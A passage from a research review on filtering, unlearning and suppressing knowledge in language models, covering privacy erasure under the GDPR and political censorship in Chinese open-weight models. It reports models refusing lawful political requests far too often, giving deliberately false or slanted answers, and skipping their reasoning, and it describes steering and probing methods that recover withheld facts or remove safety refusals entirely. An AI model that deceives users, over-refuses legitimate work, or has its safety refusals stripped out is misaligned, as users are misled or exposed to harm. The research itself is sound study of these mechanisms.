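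Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a safe substitute for hazardous knowledge. This reduced the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. Rathi and Radford labeled the tokens with SAEs and then trained classifiers that need less compute on those labels, so interpretability tools can help even before a model is trained. For their largest models, learning the medical material took 7,000 times as much compute after filtering. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because most of the evidence on unlearning comes from small models.

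*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression. It alternated ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent on the unwanted material, again using medicine as a substitute for hazardous knowledge. To match an unfiltered model, a model with one billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Gradient ascent, which ruined Llama in the TRIAGE tests, may be less destructive here because ordinary training continues alongside it. Stronger suppression still reduced performance on other text, though this trade-off improved as models got larger.

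These two results concern medicine, which nobody wants to remove from a general assistant. Filtering out weapons knowledge may be harder if the dangerous details are scattered through ordinary biology papers. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using a hazardous document that a user puts in the prompt. Not all developers filter for specific dangers yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training runs.

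Developers can only filter training data before training. If they discover a new hazard afterwards, or a person asks for their details to be removed from a finished model, they can either retrain the model or use some form of unlearning.

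## Removing what a model knows about one person

One person's details are a much narrower target for unlearning than a subject such as virology, which has its own vocabulary. Facts about a private individual are worded like facts about anyone else. "Marta Keller was born in Lyon in 1961" and "Paul Novak was born in Porto in 1958" differ only in the name, place and year. A feature that tracks birthplaces will be active on both, so clamping it to hide Keller's birthplace would also impair the model's recall of Novak's.

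A feature for Keller alone would solve this, but an SAE is unlikely to have one, since even very large dictionaries leave out many features. The training text may also contain only a few sentences about her, leaving researchers with few examples to use in searching for such a feature.

### The right to erasure

In the European Union, a person can demand this kind of removal under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The organisation that controls the data must erase it "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies, such as when it no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent, or the processing was unlawful. Exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, research and legal claims. National law can add further exceptions, as Ireland's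 does according to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

Article 17 of the GDPR does not mention language models. A company can delete Marta Keller's row from a customer database and check that it is gone, but a language model has no such row to delete.

### A benchmark of invented authors

Researchers can't easily test unlearning on real people, because they rarely know everything a model's training data contains about someone. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024) avoids this problem by using 200 fictional authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one, based on attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs. In an early version without fixed attributes, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers".

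In TOFU, researchers train a model on all 4,000 questions and answers, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while keeping the rest. They compare the result with a retain model, which was trained only on the authors to be kept and so shows how a model behaves when it has never seen the others. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

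The comparison uses a truth ratio for each question:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer),

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. Suppose a model gives the correct genre a probability of 0.6 and the wrong genres an average of 0.2. R is then 0.33, which suggests that it knows the author. A model that has never seen the author might give both about 0.3, so that R is 1. A statistical test compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retain model. Its p-value serves as the score for forgetting, and a value below 0.05 means the test can tell the two models apart.

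This is a better target than making the correct answer as unlikely as possible, because an abnormally low probability would also reveal that someone had tampered with the model. But a high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and the test can miss small differences when there are few questions, as with the 40 involved in forgetting two authors.

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the authors to be kept. No method reached 0.05 when the target was two authors, even after ten passes through the data. Some methods reached it with larger targets, but by then the models were nearly useless. When asked about one author's plans, a Llama-2-7B model began a sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running".

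The side effects were stronger for knowledge that more closely resembled the target. Using gradient difference to remove knowledge of ten invented authors from Llama-2-7B made its answers about the other invented authors much worse. Its answers about real authors declined less, and its general knowledge hardly changed.

TOFU is easier than a real removal request in some ways. It supplies the exact text to forget and the exact text to keep, and Maini and colleagues acknowledge that either is hard to find in practice. The model also learns about the authors from tidy questions during brief extra training. Knowledge learned from scattered web pages during the main training may be harder to isolate.

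### Why ordinary SAEs miss a narrow target

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that standard SAEs do badly on such targets because of how they are trained. Suppose an activation is a sum of parts, one for each concept, and define a concept's energy E_j as the average squared length of its part. If the parts are uncorrelated, and so are the errors in rebuilding them, the reconstruction loss is

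L_rec = Σ E_j(1 − C_j),

where C_j is the share of concept j's energy that the SAE captures. If English sentence structure has an energy of 300 and everything specific to Marta Keller has an energy of 1, capturing an extra 1% of the first lowers the loss by 3, while capturing all of the second lowers it by only 1. Training therefore favours the background, even though Keller's part may be what determines the model's answers about her.

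To measure the gap, they recorded activations in the fourth-last layer of a Qwen model. They found the three directions along which activations on the background text (Wikipedia text and text about the authors to be kept) varied most, then removed those directions from the activations on the authors to be forgotten. The variance along the three background directions was about 3.79 million. The variance along the three strongest directions in the remaining activations was about 11,500, or 329 times less.

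Removing the largest directions would shrink almost any set of activations, so 329 is not the ratio between the background and everything the model represents about the authors. Zehavi and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the gap is far larger than for a random split of the same data. The formula also depends on idealised assumptions, since real concepts overlap, so it explains why an SAE might miss a person without proving that it must.

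### Training an SAE to separate one author

The SCALPEL method changes what the SAE learns. It first rewrites the questions and answers about each author in many forms, such as biographies, encyclopedia-style passages, multi-step questions and adversarial instructions. A translation model then translates these into French, Spanish or German and back. The wording changes but names, dates and titles stay the same, so what the versions share should be closer to the facts themselves.

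The SAE still learns to reconstruct activations with few features, but training adds a contrastive loss. For a token i from a text about a given author, let A⁺ be the sum of exp(sim/τ) over other tokens about that author and A⁻ the same sum over background tokens. Here sim is the cosine similarity between two tokens' lists of feature activations, with each activation weighted by the length of its decoder direction, and τ is a constant. The loss is

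ℓ(i) = −log [A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻)].

For example, when τ = 0.5, one matching token with a similarity of 0.9 and one background token with a similarity of 0.5 give a loss of 0.37. Lowering the background similarity to zero reduces the loss to 0.15. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the SAE to use the same features for different texts about one author and other features for the background.

SCALPEL also splits the dictionary into two blocks, one for structure that many texts share and one for the targets. Only features in the second block are candidates for removal. Each gets a selectivity score for author a,

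s_q = μ_q(a) / (μ_q + ε),

where μ_q is the feature's average activation, weighted as before, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that averages 5 on texts about the author and 0.2 on the background scores about 25. SCALPEL keeps the features above a threshold, or the best one if none qualifies, and subtracts them while the model runs:

h' = h − α Σ z_q d_q.

The actual formula also converts between the SAE's standardised units and the model's own. Setting α = 1 ablates a feature, removing its contribution. Larger values reverse the contribution, so α = 4 changes it from 2 to −6. The search for the best setting covered strengths up to 32. The system uses the same features for every prompt, and the formula changes nothing where they are inactive, so the system does not need to recognise a name first.

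A high threshold limits the average size of the change on background text. If every chosen feature scores at least 10, that average is at most α/10 times the features' combined average activation on the author. This bound doesn't measure how the change affects answers, and the change could still be large on an individual sentence about someone else.

### Forgetting and retention in three models

Zehavi and colleagues tested SCALPEL on TOFU with chat versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They compared it with standard SAEs trained on the same layer and used the same procedure to select and subtract features, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the training objective.

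The new objective produced much more selective features. In Qwen, the five best features for each author had an average score of about 1.9 in the standard SAE, meaning they were only about twice as active on the author as on the background. The average was 4.0 with the contrastive loss alone and 24.5 with both the contrastive loss and the split dictionary.

The main results are curves showing how much ability each model loses as the probability of the forgotten answers falls. In all three models, standard SAEs suppressed the answers only with a large loss of other abilities. SCALPEL came close to the best available trade-off, but Zehavi and colleagues describe it only as competitive with gradient difference and RMU.

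Scores from the tuning stage show the same pattern. Each score is the average probability of the correct answer on two sets of questions outside the target, minus the probability on the questions the model should forget. "Contrastive SAE" means SCALPEL without the split dictionary.

| Method | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
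| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

These are the best of 20 to 25 trials for each method, so the small differences among the last four rows mean little. The contrastive loss clearly helps. The split dictionary made no visible difference here, although it raised the selectivity score sixfold. When Zehavi and colleagues tested 50 features one at a time, those with higher scores generally suppressed answers with less damage, but there were many exceptions.

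The tuning score also improves when the probability of a forgotten answer falls below what a model never trained on the author would give it. The final tests include comparisons with such a model, but the search used to choose the settings did not.

Gradient difference looks far better in the study by Zehavi and colleagues than it did in the 2024 study by Maini and colleagues. Maini and colleagues used fixed settings for a set number of training passes and judged the result with a stricter statistical test. Zehavi and colleagues searched for good settings and saved a copy of the model every 20 training steps, because gradient difference destroyed the target knowledge within the first pass. The choice of when to stop training evidently matters a lot.

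SCALPEL's features may not be specific to individual people. Several authors shared the same features, and suppressing ten authors took far fewer than 50 features. Sharing saves computation, but removing one author could affect another. Training contrasts the forgotten authors with the background but not with each other, so the features may partly track whether an author is in the group to be forgotten. In practice, requests arrive one at a time, and each new one would require either retraining the SAE on all the targets so far or adding another filter, which slows every answer.

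Zehavi and colleagues do not claim certified deletion from the model's parameters. The information may survive in other layers or return when someone switches off SCALPEL's filter. RMU's suppression is also easy to reverse with further training, and SCALPEL has the advantage that people can inspect and adjust its intervention. Neither method was compared with a simple filter that blocks answers containing the person's name. A hosted service could add such a filter without an SAE, though it would also block answers about other people with the same name.

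### Erasing private details from the weights

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, reject steering as a way to protect privacy because it has to be repeated every time the model runs. Their method, FeatureErase, instead sets some of the model's weights to zero, using SAE features to choose which ones.

The PrivacyParaRel data set contains 1,500 invented facts, split equally among phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses. Each fact comes with six wordings, such as "What is Casey Thompson's phone number?" and "How can I reach Casey Thompson by phone?" The phone numbers are random apart from the prefix, so a model that gives the right one has almost certainly learned it from the training data, whereas a writer's genre in TOFU is much easier to guess.

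After training Gemma 2 on these facts, Chen and colleagues find the SAE features that are most active on them. They use the decoder to measure how much each feature affects each neuron (an entry of the MLP's internal vector), and zero the matching weights where the effect exceeds 0.1. The comparison method looks for neurons instead of features and zeroes every weight leading out of the ones it selects.

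For both methods, the table's first two columns give the percentage of private questions that the edited model failed to answer correctly, and the last column gives the percentage of unrelated questions that it answered correctly.

| Model and method | Original wording | Reworded | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, features | 81 | 77 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 2B, neurons | 62 | 25 | 19 |
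| Gemma 2 9B, features | 70 | 67 | 65 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 58 | 20 | 20 |

Editing features worked better than editing neurons on every measure, most clearly on reworded questions. Editing neurons kept many details out of answers to the original questions, but people could still get them by rewording the questions. FeatureErase's results barely changed with the wording. It also changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict ordinary text, about a third as much as editing neurons did.

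These results are still poor for someone who wants a home address removed. The 2B model still answered 23% of the reworded questions correctly, and the 9B model 33%. The side effects are hard to judge because Chen and colleagues do not report how many unrelated questions the models answered before the edit. In the neuron results, the edited 2B model still answered 75% of the reworded private questions but only 19% of the unrelated ones, so either the edit mostly damaged unrelated knowledge or the model never knew many of those answers.

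A single score for unrelated questions also cannot show whether the edit spared other people's phone numbers, which would be the closest equivalent to the fictional authors a model should still remember in TOFU. Neuron editing is a weak baseline. Comparing the method with RMU or gradient difference, then running a relearning test, would better show whether features help.

Some of the same paper's general evidence for removing features rather than neurons is also doubtful. On ordinary facts, removing features lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85% in the 2B model, compared with 45% for neurons. But Chen and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction. Zehavi and colleagues found that using a reconstruction harmed their models even before they removed a feature, so some of the 85% drop may come from reconstruction error.

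### Whether suppression could count as erasure

Article 17 applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (Opinion 28/2024, reported in Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*). Parameters that look meaningless to a person may still allow individuals to be identified, according to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*.

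According to Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, if it is unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data through queries. Authorities have to decide this case by case. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counts 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the Board's opinion and expects national authorities to reach different conclusions.

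The part of the test about queries partly supports suppression. If nobody can get Keller's address out of a hosted model, a provider could argue that the data is no longer practically accessible. FeatureErase would not meet that standard, and SCALPEL would first have to withstand determined attempts to extract the facts. However, a model passes the test only if it is anonymous with respect to everyone in its training data. Hiding one person's data does not achieve that, and the test does not establish what the developer owes that person.

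The wording of Article 17 suggests that suppression is not enough, because it requires the organisation to "erase" the data and suppression leaves it in the weights. The article takes available technology and cost into account only for a separate duty, which requires an organisation that has made the data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it about the request. If a model's weights count as personal data, the developer of an open-weight model might have to notify the people running copies, who could ignore the notice or never see it.

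Authorities can do more than require a filter. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists possible measures including fines, deletion of training data and an order to retrain the model. These apply when a developer broke the law in training the model, not whenever one person asks for erasure.

An authority that accepted unlearning would also need a way to check it. Maini and colleagues cite a proof that in some settings nobody can verify unlearning, even with a record of the entire training process. Even a thousand failed attempts to extract an address would not prove that the model had unlearned it.

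A provider could delete the person's text from its training data, suppress the answers in the current model and train the next one without the text. Suppression creates its own privacy problem, because to build a SCALPEL filter the provider has to collect the facts and write many new versions of them. It can delete these afterwards, but the filter still identifies the features that respond to that person, and anyone who obtained both the filter and the model could try reversing its sign to bring the facts out.

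## Politically censored facts in Chinese open-weight models

Most of the restrictions described so far were imposed experimentally on models that would otherwise answer, but Chinese developers have already released models that refuse questions about politically sensitive facts or answer them falsely. Published research suggests they did this by training the models and filtering their services, and contains no evidence that they edited individual features. Many of these models have open weights, so researchers elsewhere have used steering and probes to study how the restriction works and how much of the restricted information the models still contain.

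### What the models withhold and what the law requires

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects the government had censored online. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the prompts, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%.

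Other answers were false or left out the main point. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship said the government manages the internet according to law and omitted the blocking system known as the Great Firewall. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers lacked the key parts of the correct answer, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range.

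Some of these failures may be gaps in knowledge, since decades of censorship have kept some information off the Chinese websites that supply training text. Pan and Xu doubt that this explains the whole difference between Chinese and American models, because refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English in the same model than between Chinese and American models. The difference between the two groups of models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. They caution that their comparison cannot show that regulation caused the refusals.

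The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4, as Pan and Xu quote it, requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. Article 21 punishes violations under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS.

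These categories are broad, so developers have to decide how to apply them to individual questions. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused least often of the four Chinese models. This fits the idea that the rules increased refusals, but the evidence comes from only one model.

### Refusals, deflections and slanted answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the city names and the word for the government between versions. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented country. Kimi, for example, offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but not for the same petition in a Chinese one. American models showed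 a smaller gap, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models were less selective than these censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the four could tell the two kinds of request apart when asked, labelling 95% of this criticism correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may let their models refuse too much because the law punishes developers only when models refuse too little, though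 the researchers cannot rule out a side effect of safety training.

Counting only refusals understates the restriction. When Liu and colleagues made political requests in Chinese, 23% of the answers avoided the task without refusing it, for instance by sending the user to official channels. In English, 2% of the answers did this.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) measures slant in the answers of Alibaba's Qwen models, using a language model to rate them from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points). Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 4 of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but their answers scored 5.00 on average. Counting only refusals would make it look as if censorship had ended. Frank describes this as a shift from refusal to slanted answers, but the older Qwen2.5-7B already gave slanted answers, scoring 4.33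 and refusing only one question. Chinese models also differ a lot from one another. On 32 questions in Chinese, human reviewers found official framing in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but judged 88% of the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B accurate.

Some of the censorship takes place outside the model. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* that DeepSeek's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which suggests a separate filter. People who run the downloaded weights avoid such a filter, but the effects of training remain in the weights, whatever country they are used in.

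### Suppressed reasoning in distilled DeepSeek models

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which normally works through a question in writing before it answers. DeepSeek also released smaller distilled models, which it trained on R1's outputs. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) noticed that three of these, built on Qwen 2.5, often skipped the reasoning when a prompt was politically sensitive. The table shows percentages for 1,455 sensitive prompts, 513 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones.

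| Model size | Reasoning skipped: sensitive | Harmful | Harmless | Refused: sensitive | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 59.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.6 |
| 7 billion | 75.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 32.4 | 23.0 |
| 32 billion | 74.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 43.6 | 25.7 |

Nearly all the refusals of sensitive prompts came without reasoning. In another 33% to 44% of cases, the model skipped the reasoning but still answered, often in line with the Chinese government's position. Cyberey and Evans call the pattern "thought suppression". They conclude that DeepSeek gave political topics priority over safety, because the models refused sensitive prompts more often than harmful ones. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because one of the two sets of sensitive prompts contains questions picked because an earlier Qwen model refused them.

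To find a direction for this behaviour, Cyberey and Evans gave each prompt a score,

s = P(skip reasoning) − P(start reasoning),

which runs from −1 to 1. They averaged the activations on prompts with high and low scores, weighted by the score, and took the difference as a direction v of length 1. Let r be an activation's position along v, measured from the average for prompts with scores near zero, and let k be its position when the model is almost certain to skip. Their steering then amounts to clamping r to λk, where λ sets the strength and direction.

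For the 7-billion-weight model, Cyberey and Evans report a high correlation between position along v and the suppression score on prompts not used to find the direction. They show it in a plot but give no coefficient in the text. Sensitive prompts had the highest average position, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Steering with positive values of λ made the model more likely to skip its reasoning, negative values made it more likely to reason, and zero left the two about equally likely.

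Only examples support the claim that restored reasoning leads to true answers. With λ = −1, the model listed reasons why the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests are a taboo subject in China, including government censorship. Asked about Taiwan, it first defended the One-China principle, then at λ = −0.5 acknowledged that the issue was complex, and at λ = −1.5 called Taiwan an independent nation. That setting is outside the range of −1 to 1 that the method was designed for. The answer may reflect a view that training had suppressed, or strong steering may have reversed the model's position.

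### How much the models still know

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, measured the remaining knowledge more systematically. Their test has 90 questions and over 1,500 reference facts on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They compared ordinary answers with those obtained by several methods for drawing out withheld knowledge.

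The table shows the percentage of reference facts that each model stated or contradicted over ten answers to each question. A fact counts as stated if the model gave it correctly more often than it contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. "Best method" is the method that led that model to state the most facts.

| Model | Stated, ordinary answers | Stated, best method | Contradicted, ordinary answers | Contradicted, best method |
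|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 85.9 | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5 | 73.2 | 43.8 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 92.0 | 24.8 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 30.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 32.2 | 7.2 |

None of the methods supplied information about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the models. This is good evidence that training suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it. This conclusion also fits the results on unlearning, where hazardous knowledge often returned after a little further training. No method stopped the false answers completely.

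The models' activations also carry information about which of their answers are false. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements, unrelated to China, that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. On the censored answers, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers) was 71% in Qwen3-32B and 83% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Asking the same models to judge the answers as though another model had written them worked at least as well, at 86% and 83%. The models can therefore classify many of their own false answers as false, which distinguishes these answers from ordinary gaps in knowledge.

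Probes need to be tested on new material. Frank trained probes on 48 prompts, using activations with 4,096 entries, and they separated sensitive prompts from neutral ones perfectly. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also fit those labels perfectly. On topics left out of the training, probes trained on the real labels reached 94% to 100% accuracy at each model's best layer, while those trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

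### Why steering worked in one study and failed in another

Casademunt and colleagues also steered the two smaller models along a general truthfulness direction, which raised the share of facts stated from 68.8% to 84.9% in Qwen3-32B and from 26.5% to 39.5% in Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model refused a question about young people's political opinions before steering and gave a balanced answer afterward.

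Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, found no such effect. Steering Qwen3-4B-Base at five layers and six strengths (30 configurations) recovered none of the five facts tested. Sanchez concludes that censorship is too entangled with other information for a single direction to separate.

The null result supports a much narrower conclusion. The five facts concerned subjects such as terrorism detection, content moderation and financial fraud, rather than Chinese political history. A larger Qwen chat model answered questions on all five without refusing, so Alibaba probably had not censored them. The tested model was also a base version, without the chat training that usually teaches refusals. Steering may therefore have had little suppression to undo.

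Sanchez then trained an adapter, a small network with 786,432 weights that corrects the activation after the last layer, just before the model scores the next token. The rest of the model stays unchanged. Sanchez measured success by the margin

m = log P(true statement) − max log P(false statement),

where the maximum runs over several false alternatives. A positive margin means that the model prefers the true statement. The adapter corrected all five of the facts that steering had missed, but it had trained on those same five.

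A better test used 31 facts about subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Hong Kong. Sanchez trained the adapter on 15 facts and tested it on the other 16, using five random splits for each of three model sizes. Two adapter designs learned all 15 training facts in every run. Their average success rate on the held-out facts ranged from 11% to 39%, and individual runs succeeded on between zero and nine of the 16.

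This is not clearly an improvement. Sanchez gives the success rate without an adapter as 6.5% on the held-out facts, but also lists Qwen3-8B as passing 14 of the full 31 (45%) without an adapter, and does not reconcile the two figures. If 45% is the right comparison, the adapter made the model worse on facts it had not trained on. The margin also sums the log-probabilities of all the words, so a long true statement can score lower than a shorter false one for reasons unrelated to politics. The written answers are encouraging but cover only three questions. One answer from the adapted model described the Tiananmen protests more directly, while another, on Xinjiang, added the government's "counter-terrorism" framing.

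Frank found that steering against censorship can also create new falsehoods. In Qwen3-8B, Frank subtracted 2 to 20 times the activation's component along a direction for politically sensitive topics, which reverses the component instead of just removing it. The model stopped refusing, but only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate, while 39% named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and 20% gave the wrong date. Frank concludes that this model stores the facts and the censorship along the same direction. The strength of the steering may also have contributed, although steering along a direction for refusing harmful requests never produced a wrong event.

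In three other models, one of them from Microsoft, the same kind of edit produced no wrong events. Accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four, though Frank describes the outcome as accurate answers without censorship.

### Who decides what is false or sensitive

Cyberey and Evans used the same kind of clamping on ordinary safety refusals. In Gemma-2B, steering one way lowered the average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests from 94% to 2%, and steering the other way raised it from 1% to 100% on harmless instructions. The calculation is the same whether the model is refusing to discuss a weapon or a massacre. People call the refusal safety when it stops a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen and censorship when it hides a government's crimes. Reversing it might count as removing a safeguard in the first case and correcting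 the model in the second, though China's regulator could describe the second as removing a safeguard too.

Evidence can settle the factual parts of this disagreement. For example, Liu Xiaobo was not a Japanese scientist, regardless of how sensitive the topic is. Taiwan's status is harder to settle because people who agree on the facts still disagree about what makes a country independent. Whether a true statement is too sensitive to share is a separate question, and a truth probe cannot measure that.

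Measuring censorship requires choosing a source to treat as correct. Casademunt and colleagues took their reference facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and checked them with Google's Gemini. This is reasonable for well-documented events, but an error shared by both American models would count against a Chinese model that got the fact right.

Nor is political restriction only a Chinese problem. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates for questions about political figures when the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT answered in Russian. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek-R1, refused political content with little sign of malicious intent. Influence can also cross borders through language. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English,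 according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’...*

One answer is to leave the decision to developers. Its main premise, from Cyberey and Evans, is that no universal standard of harmful content exists, so providers unavoidably impose some values of their own. A provider could also refuse more requests from children and fewer from businesses under contract, much as search engines offer different safety settings. But Cyberey and Evans present this discretion more as unavoidable than as ideal, and warn that it can threaten users' freedom. A company may also restrict a subject because of commercial or political pressure.

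A legal mandate gives the decision to the state. China's Measures justify their restrictions on grounds of national security, unity and social stability, and also aim to protect privacy and encourage innovation. A legal mandate can protect people from a company's choices. The GDPR's right to erasure, for example, lets a person overrule a developer who would rather keep the data. The argument for legal mandates is weakest when the facts concern the government that writes the law, since it has an interest in hiding its own conduct. Even a precise legal aim can become a much broader restriction in practice, as the refusals of simple criticism suggest.

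Public disclosure can be justified without settling who should decide. Cyberey and Evans argue that knowledge of how these mechanisms work should be published, because companies and governments could otherwise use it in ways that harm society. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user who receives a refusal sees it. Deflections and slanted answers are even harder to notice.

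A useful disclosure would list the restricted subjects, identify who required the restriction, and specify whether it is in the weights or the service. It would also include test results in each language, counting evasive and false answers as well as refusals. This would extend the documentation that Dang and colleagues recommend for unlearned models. Cyberey and Evans acknowledge that openness carries a risk, since a method that could help a dissident read censored history could also help a criminal write phishing messages. For hazardous biology, a developer could limit that risk by publishing the subject and the test results but not the direction or features used to suppress it.
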